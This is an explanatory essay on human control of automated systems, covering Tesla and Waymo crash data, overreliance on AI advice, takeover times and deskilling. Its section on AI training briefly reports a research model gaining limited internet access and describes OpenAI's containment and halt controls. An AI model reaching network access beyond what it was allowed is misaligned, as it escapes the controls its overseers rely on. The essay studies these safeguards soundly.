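As in 2016, the NTSB blamed both drivers and a design that let the car's driver disengage from driving. It said Tesla also contributed to the crash by failing to limit where the system worked, as did the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), by failing to develop a way to check such limits. NHTSA had replied that it had no plans to develop one and would act if it found a defect. The NTSB's report on a 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, also lists the operational design domain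 (the conditions in which a system is designed to work) and weak federal oversight among its safety issues.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update added alerts and further checks on drivers who used the steering function off controlled-access highways, but it did not restrict the function to those highways. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate, after cars that had received it crashed.

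A geofence would have made the driver in Delray Beach steer for himself, and the NTSB thinks an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. Even so, he might have set the cruise control and looked away. The crash is strong evidence that a limit stated only in the manual can fail, but it cannot show how many lives an enforced limit would save.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are an example of a system whose limits the operator enforces. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in areas the company has chosen. The public service started in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024.

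The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Their previous study, of 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers had.

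In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made an independent comparison. They read the reports that companies must file and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, because the companies also had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. The table compares their results, which they have submitted to a journal, with more recent figures from Waymo.

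| Source and miles without a driver | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million (2021–2024) | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million (2021–2024) | With injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, 271 million (to June 2026) | With injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
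| Waymo, 271 million (to June 2026) | With serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin the rate was about the same as for human drivers, but Waymo had only two such crashes there, in about half a million miles.

### Limits or better technology

Waymo's cars might crash less than human drivers because they drive well or because they stay in places where driving is easy. The cars did not use motorways during the study period, but this cannot explain the result because Teoh and colleagues removed motorways from the human figures too.

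Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the cars may have spent more of their time on slow streets than human drivers did. Nobody outside the company can correct for this without knowing how many miles the cars drove at each speed limit.

The boundaries sometimes include difficult streets, though. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimated that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, using an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's estimate is 6.71, after weighting the figures towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adjusting for unreported crashes. The adjustment for unreported crashes raises the rate by only about half, so most of the gap probably comes from which streets each team counted. If so, Waymo's cars drive in a part of the region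 where people crash unusually often.

The kinds of crash also suggest that the driving itself is better. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Quiet streets should reduce both by a similar amount. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all US operators, using a method that needs no mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the two were equally common. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could exaggerate the difference by causing more drivers to hit them from behind, but Jang found no sign of this.

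Waymo's safety figures do not show how much is due to the limits and how much to the technology, because the company improved its software as it added cities. Its cars may drive well partly because they enter only places the company has prepared for. Isolating the effect of the limits would require running the same software inside and outside them, which would be dangerous. The injury figures are also harder to interpret because about half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt.

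Limiting where a car may drive is not enough by itself either. Waymo's rival Cruise also ran driverless cars within set limits, and 88% of its reportable driverless crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. In 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations. Its crash rate per mile is unknown. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The favourable rates therefore cover only Waymo, which had little reason to hide them.

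### AI training without live internet access

For an AI model, a network boundary works much like a geofence. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI was strengthening its network controls to separate riskier work from the internet. The company also wanted to keep a breach of one job from automatically opening up the wider network. Less than a month later, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

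According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Cutting off internet access changes the model's surroundings, while the halt is a fallback state, and the two work better together. The 35 seconds in OpenAI's account begin when somebody gives the order, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. A model with internet access could do a good deal of damage before either period ended, so the delay matters less without access. The speed of the halt also does not show whether staff would recognise when to use it.

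Most AI products cannot work under this limit. An agent that books flights, for example, has to contact the airline. OpenAI therefore requires one review before its own staff can use a research model and another before release. This resembles opening a taxi service city by city, but it is much harder to list everything an agent might reach through the internet than to mark a city's boundary on a map.

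## Giving people and machines a compatible picture of the situation

A driver can keep a car within its limits only if she knows what they are and notices when the car is near one. The second of the four properties therefore calls for compatible representations, which means that the people's and the machine's pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities must fit together. A person's picture is her mental model of the system, which she uses to explain what the system is doing, predict what it will do next and decide how to act. The machine's picture is the data and assumptions in its software, such as an estimate of how quickly a driver can take the wheel.

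The two pictures can differ. The car needs exact distances to the lane markings, but the driver does not. She knows why she is making the trip, which usually makes no difference to the car. Problems arise when the pictures conflict over something that one side relies on the other to do.

### Mode confusion

One such conflict concerns control authority, or how far the design permits and enables a person or machine to steer the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a car can become unsafe if the driver thinks the automation is in control while the automation is set to leave control to her. For example, a car might have one lever that switches on both the cruise control and a steering assistant. If only the cruise control starts because the road markings are faded, the driver could miss the small dashboard symbol showing that the steering assistant is off.

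| Who the driver thinks is steering | Who steers under the software's current setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car | The car | The car follows the lane |
| The driver | The driver | The driver follows the lane |
| The car | The driver | Nobody steers |
| The driver | The car | Both turn the wheel, perhaps in different directions |

The last two rows are examples of mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about which mode an automatic system is in. This differs from the fading attention that Bainbridge described, because the driver may be alert and watching the road. On a straight stretch, she may get no sign of her mistake until the first bend. Giving the steering assistant its own switch might help, as might a steering wheel that shakes whenever the assistant is off and she isn't holding the wheel. Telling her to concentrate would not help much.

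Software can also be wrong about the driver. If it treats a hand on the wheel as proof of attention, the car may return control to someone who is reading a message.

### Four design methods

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend co-active design for working out which representations a system needs. Designers go through a task step by step and ask what the person and the machine must each be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. For example, a car that steers itself on a motorway may have to return control at the exit. The driver must be able to see that the car is steering, predict that it will stop doing so at the exit, and take over. The car must detect whether the driver is watching the road, predict how long she needs to take over, and be able to get her attention. If drivers need ten seconds and the planned warning comes five seconds before the exit, the designers can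 find the fault before they build anything.

Ecological interface design uses knowledge of how people process information to make complex data easy to take in. If a dashboard shows speed, distance and grip as separate figures, the driver has to work out whether she can stop in time. A display could instead shade the stretch of road the car needs to stop, so she sees at once when another vehicle is inside it.

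A machine can also signal what it is about to do, in words or through its movements. Before changing lanes, for instance, a car might drift slightly towards the line and wait to see whether the driver steers back. If she doesn't react, she may agree with the lane change or she may not be paying attention, so the car would need other evidence that she is attentive.

Finally, engineers have to test the machine's assumptions about people. They can equip its planning software with models of human behaviour that psychologists have already checked against data. They can also have the machine infer people's goals from their actions, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that this technique is enough, because it usually assumes that people plan rationally, and people depart from rationality in systematic ways. For example, a pedestrian who takes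 a longer route may enjoy the walk, or may not know about the shorter one.

### A car meets a pedestrian

Designers of an automated car have to decide whether it needs to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also her height, age, goals and intentions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it. One way to answer it, in keeping with the tracking condition, is to ask of each feature whether the car should behave differently if only that feature were different.

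| Pedestrian | Are position and path enough? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| An adult halfway across the road | Yes | Nothing, since the car has to stop anyway |
| An adult standing at the kerb | No | Whether she means to cross or is waiting for a bus |
| A child standing at the kerb | No | That a child may run out without looking |

A camera can mistake a short adult for a child, and it is hard to judge someone's intention from their posture. The designers could avoid both problems by having the car slow down for anyone at the kerb. A simpler picture of pedestrians would then be enough, but the car would drive very slowly along every busy street.

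A pedestrian needs to know whether an automated car has detected her and will stop. Pedestrians used to get this information from the driver's eyes, and an automated car could provide it by braking early enough for them to notice. Anyone supervising from inside the car needs the same information early enough to brake. A light on the front of the car would help the pedestrian but not the supervisor.

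The hiring program and the people using it have to work from the same definition of competence. The employer may think of teamwork as settling disputes, while the program scores it from words and expressions that were common among highly rated staff. The scores could then be consistent but measure something the employer did not ask for.

### Feeling informed, following and catching

Much of this work assumes that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI reaches its decisions. Liu and Xu state this assumption but do not test it. Most experiments that do test it study decision aids, in which a program gives an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person decides whether to accept it. These experiments examine the person's picture of the machine but not the machine's picture of the person.

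They measure three outcomes that are easy to mix up:

- **Feeling informed:** how well people think they understand the machine, and how confident they are.
- **Following:** how often they accept the machine's answer when it is right.
- **Catching:** how often they reject the machine's answer when it is wrong and give the right one.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) is a review of 22 studies, from which Raees and Papangelis concluded that trust ratings do not measure whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. For example, someone who accepts every answer would get a perfect score for following the AI when it is right and a zero for catching its mistakes.

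If a program is right with probability *p*, and a person follows a share *f* of its right answers and catches a share *c* of its wrong ones, their accuracy together is:

*pf* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose a person accepts 90% of a program's right answers and corrects 50% of its wrong ones. If the program is right 60% of the time, the two together are right 74% of the time, better than the program alone. If the program is right 95% of the time, the two together are right only 88% of the time, because the person now rejects many more right answers than she corrects wrong ones.

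An explanation can make people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern. Each person answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, hardly changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

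### Evidence from before language models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the older research. It is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

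| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

So the AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two would have done better alone. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. For classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

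Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. This is strong evidence against expecting them to help in general. It doesn't rule out a benefit in particular tasks, because results varied widely between experiments and there were too few studies to examine specific combinations, such as one kind of explanation with one kind of AI.

An average effect of zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe earlier experiments in which people and AI were about equally accurate. Explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and when it was wrong, they did worse than they would have alone. Vasconcelos et al. argue that explanations can still reduce overreliance in some conditions.

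Another approach, known as cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with its stated confidence. Others had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or commit to an answer first.

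| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people caught, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary explanations. People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. A hospital might still prefer forced thinking if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer, but this experiment tested members of the public on pictures of food.

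### Explanations from language models

Language models write much more fluent explanations than the charts and lists in the older experiments, but people have still mostly relied on them too much. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared answers from an invented chatbot. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links to sources led them to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Both raised people's confidence, so a company that measured only how users felt would have missed this difference.

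People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, and a better model might produce fewer contradictions and still give some wrong answers.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or whether students would pass a course, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but they were no more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. More persuasive wording did not improve accuracy either.

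The clearest exception comes from two further experiments by Cohen and colleagues, one with visual puzzles and one with logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI got exactly 60% of them right, and assigned 20 people to each kind of help.

| Task and help | Following | Catching | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
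| Puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The 57.0% follows from the formula above.) The differences between kinds of help on the puzzles could be due to chance. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations, which came from GPT-5, helped people both follow its correct advice and catch its errors. This is probably because people can check a verbal argument against the question, whereas a description of shapes still leaves them to solve the puzzle. If so, an explanation is useful when it makes checking easier. But the groups were small, and even with the best help people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

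### Questions about an AI's plan

AI agents often present a plan before they act, which lets the user correct a misunderstanding early. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking users questions about the plan helps. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

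Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the evidence for this is weak. People who got these questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who got what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with none. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

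Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that had a positive influence, and common kinds of explanation and displays of uncertainty among those that had no effect. But in 20 of their 22 studies, the participants were lay people, often working on tasks unrelated to their expertise. The experiment with plans suggests that a method that worked for pictures of meals may not work for long documents.

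A user's behaviour may reveal overreliance before the result does. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted plausible false information in a language model's answers and recorded how users responded. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 77 participants solved quizzes, summarized articles and planned trips. Those who passed on more of the false information tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task first, and some accepted a false statement even after hesitating over it. Carelessness may explain both these habits and the passing on of false information, so stopping people from copying might not make them more careful. But software could use these signs to form its picture of the user, which experiments on explanations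 leave out.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI. The best recent result is for the first kind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI check whether 1,918 sentences written by a language model were accurate. The AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a rating, repeating the process 50 times for each sentence. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

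The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding about sources, and suggests that people can catch a machine's errors without understanding how it works if they can check its claims some other way.

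As people became better at the task, the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made people less accurate. A company that tests its design only on new users could therefore keep a feature that makes experienced users less accurate.

Dividing the work by confidence also leaves most of it unchecked. Based on Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and about 125 of these errors were among the 1,638 higher-confidence sentences that no person reviewed.

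## Matching responsibility to ability, authority and time

A person who understands what a machine is doing may still be unable to intervene. A driver who sees a truck ahead needs time to brake, and a recruiter who notices an unfair score needs permission to change it. The third of the four properties therefore requires people to have the ability and authority to carry out their responsibilities.

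Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues base this property on a rule from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on human–machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Authority is what the design and the rules permit someone to do. Machines can have both, but only people can have responsibility. None of the three is measured in units, so the inequality signs are best read as comparing tasks. People should be responsible only for tasks they have authority over, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to do.

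A recruiter has more responsibility than authority if they must answer for a hiring program's rejections but cannot change the pass mark. A manager with the final say on every hire may have more authority than ability after getting used to signing whatever list the program produces.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state the rule correctly but later reverse its first half, writing that "authority should not be smaller than ability". Taken literally, this would give any passenger with a pilot's licence the authority to fly the airliner.

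The rule limits how much responsibility a person may bear but sets no minimum, so a system for which nobody is responsible complies with it despite having a responsibility gap. To prevent this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that whoever exerts more control should carry more responsibility, and that a machine's ability and authority must trace back to people. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues also relate the three concepts to accountability in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

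Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated cars, the automation could take full control in an emergency that developed too fast for the driver. The law required that drivers always be able to override the automation, so the driver kept that authority even when she was less able than the automation to handle the emergency.

### A seven-second warning

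At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres a second. If it warns its driver 7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, she has about 194 metres. She uses up some of this distance before she takes over and needs the rest to stop. If the car keeps its speed *v* until she brakes and then slows at a constant rate *a*, she stops in time when:

*t*<sub>takeover</sub> + *v*/(2*a*) ≤ *t*<sub>warning</sub>

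Braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 55 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2 seconds at its initial speed. That leaves the driver 5 seconds to take over. If she needs 6, she is responsible for something she cannot do. On a wet road, where the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared, she has about 3.5 seconds to take over.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the best summary of how long people take to take over from automated driving. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the event itself if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

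An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues cite, gives average takeover times for the four most common warning times. The last two columns apply these times to a car at 100 km/h on a dry road.

| Warning | Average takeover time | Distance left | Enough to stop (55 m)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 52 m | No |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 54 m | Barely short |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 92 m | Yes |
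| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 110 m | Yes |

Drivers take back control more slowly when they are given more time, so these takeover times reflect motivation as well as ability. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. A short takeover time does not necessarily mean a safe takeover, because in some experiments drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

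Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, or 37 metres at 100 km/h. With a 7-second warning, that would bring the average takeover time to about 4.4 seconds, which is soon enough on the dry road but too late on the wet one. People were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so they may overstate how prepared a driver would be after months without having to take over.

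The average driver can usually cope with a 7-second warning, but crashes depend on the slowest drivers. The averages leave out people who never responded, and nearly all the data come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot establish how long a safe warning should be. Of the earlier reviews they describe, one considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

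Zhang and colleagues recommend prioritizing more time for drivers over new kinds of warning. Sensors that detect problems further ahead, or cars that exchange information, could provide that time. They also recommend training drivers to take over and forbidding handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. The kind of warning still matters somewhat, since people in a handful of studies responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual signal alone.

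HAVEit's cars had another way of dealing with drivers who were slow to take over. The automation gave up control only when there were clear signs that the driver had taken it, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. Without such signs, the car brought itself to a safe stop. The driver then has no deadline that could be fatal to miss, as long as the car can stop safely where it is.

### Attention reminders

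Many cars on sale give the driver less help than this. Their partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and notice by herself when something is wrong. Her ability to take over therefore depends on her attention, which tends to fade.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

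Carmakers try to prevent this with reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two further month-long studies done with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. A sensor in the steering wheel checked for small turning forces. If it detected none, the car showed a reminder, then gave louder and more visible alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

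The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. For about half of these, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%.

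Around the time of the reminders, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and drove with both hands off the wheel. A carmaker that counted only escalations would miss this and conclude that they were becoming more attentive. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and that a nudge of the wheel would stop them. Fourteen drivers are too few to estimate how common this is, and the study did not measure crashes. It does show that reminders can change the behaviour the car measures without restoring drivers' attention to the road.

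The other study lent a Volvo with Pilot Assist to 29 people. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system than without it. Volvo updated the car's software twice during the study, and one update changed the attention reminders. The group that drove after both updates was still distracted more than 30% of the time while using Pilot Assist. That group included only frequent highway drivers, so the study does not isolate the effect of the new reminders.

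A camera that watches the driver's eyes is harder to fool by nudging the steering wheel. IIHS now rates the safeguards of partial automation systems, and its top rating requires a system to monitor both gaze and hands and to use several kinds of escalating alert. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) reports that of the first 14 systems rated, one was acceptable, two were marginal and eleven were poor.

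Some systems were too slow to alert drivers. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, one Nissan system gave a disengaged driver both a sound and a visual alert after about six seconds, but seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds. The ratings measure whether a car has the recommended features, so they are not evidence that the features prevent crashes.

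### Crash rates with partial automation

In two sets of data on the same Nissan and BMW models, IIHS (2024) found little evidence that cars with supervised automation crash less, as they should if the automation worked as intended.

The first set was insurance claims, which its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, had analysed in 2021. Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding partial automation made no further difference. For the BMWs too, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, were associated with fewer such claims, but partial automation was not associated with a statistically significant further reduction.

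In the second set, police reports from 17 states, Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those with partial automation had 62% fewer. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom have much use for it. It was also largest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. For the BMWs, the analysis covered only crashes in which a car left its lane, and it found no significant effect.

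Neither dataset records whether the system was on at the time, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The cars were also between five and eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may be better. With emergency braking, the driver does all the driving except for a few seconds when she has probably failed to act. Partial automation does the easy driving and leaves her responsible for noticing when it becomes difficult, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. This contrast may explain the difference in crash rates, though these data cannot confirm it.

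### Steering together or taking turns

Most of the handovers discussed so far involve traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns steering. In shared control, both steer at once. Similarly, a rider can let a horse choose its path on a loose rein and tighten the rein at any moment without first having to take over.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider shared control promising for complex situations that can change quickly. The driver keeps her hands on the wheel and feels what the car is doing, so she can make a small correction without taking over from the car. But the driver and the car may work against each other, and it can be harder to establish afterwards which of them caused a swerve.

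When a driver makes a small steering adjustment within the lane, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep helping to steer, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop helping. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,260 regular users of these systems watched videos filmed from the driver's position and said what they would do.

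| Situation in the video | Drivers with shared steering, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely to steer to one side of the lane |
| Passing a trailer that touches the lane line | 26% more likely to steer away; 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |
| Passing a trailer that has been weaving | 29% more likely to steer away; 48% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |

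IIHS suggests that drivers may hesitate to step in if they have to switch the system back on afterwards every time. Most of the drivers questioned thought their car allowed shared steering whether or not it did, so their answers probably reflect habit more than knowledge of the design.

People chose these cars themselves, so Tesla and Ford buyers may differ in many ways besides their steering systems. Each group included one system that requires hands on the wheel and one that allows hands-free driving, so the hands-on requirement is a less likely explanation. The larger weakness is that the survey recorded what people said they would do. Researchers have also compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator, where they could observe what people did.

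### Loss of skill

Someone who has the time and attention to take over may have lost the skill to do so. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of how well doctors worked without such software after four Polish centres introduced it.

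The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

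This was an observational study, and Zhou lists several reasons for caution. The two groups of patients differed, possibly also in ways that nobody recorded. The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. There were too few examinations to check whether each doctor got worse. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per examination did not change, but they are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

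Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years, so the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used such software. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly when there is none. Such a change in habit could appear sooner than a loss of skill, but might also be easier to reverse.

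The usual remedy for loss of skill is regular practice without the machine. The Polish doctors already had such practice, because the date of an examination determined whether they used the software, and they still did many examinations unaided after it arrived. If the decline is real, working without the machine now and then may not be enough. A hospital could also measure each doctor's unaided detection rate and tell the doctor when it drops.

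Doctors still have reason to use the software. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. The loss of skill matters when the software is absent or misses something, because the doctor is then responsible for a task she may do less well than before. A hospital that matched responsibility to ability when it bought the software would therefore have to check again later.

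### Moving the responsibility

When people cannot have the necessary ability, the remaining option is to make someone else responsible. In a driverless taxi, the company, rather than the passenger, has the ability, authority and responsibility to drive. IIHS found that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers, but this does not show that moving responsibility to the company made them safer, because the taxis also have far more capable technology than cars with partial automation.

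Level 3 is between the two. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions and nobody has to watch, but a person must take over on request. Such cars are still very rare. The problem of the 7-second warning arises again with them, because a law that made the driver responsible from the moment of the warning would include several seconds in which she is still putting down her phone. Under the rule, the carmaker should remain responsible until she has had enough time to take over.

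Moving responsibility helps only if the new holder has the ability to meet it. A carmaker can improve its sensors and make its cars stop by themselves. A dealer who only sold the car can do neither, so making the dealer liable would still leave responsibility and ability mismatched.

### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents raise the same problem even when nobody is in a hurry. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. The user has full authority to refuse and can take as long as she likes.

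Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 out of 100 commands were safe.

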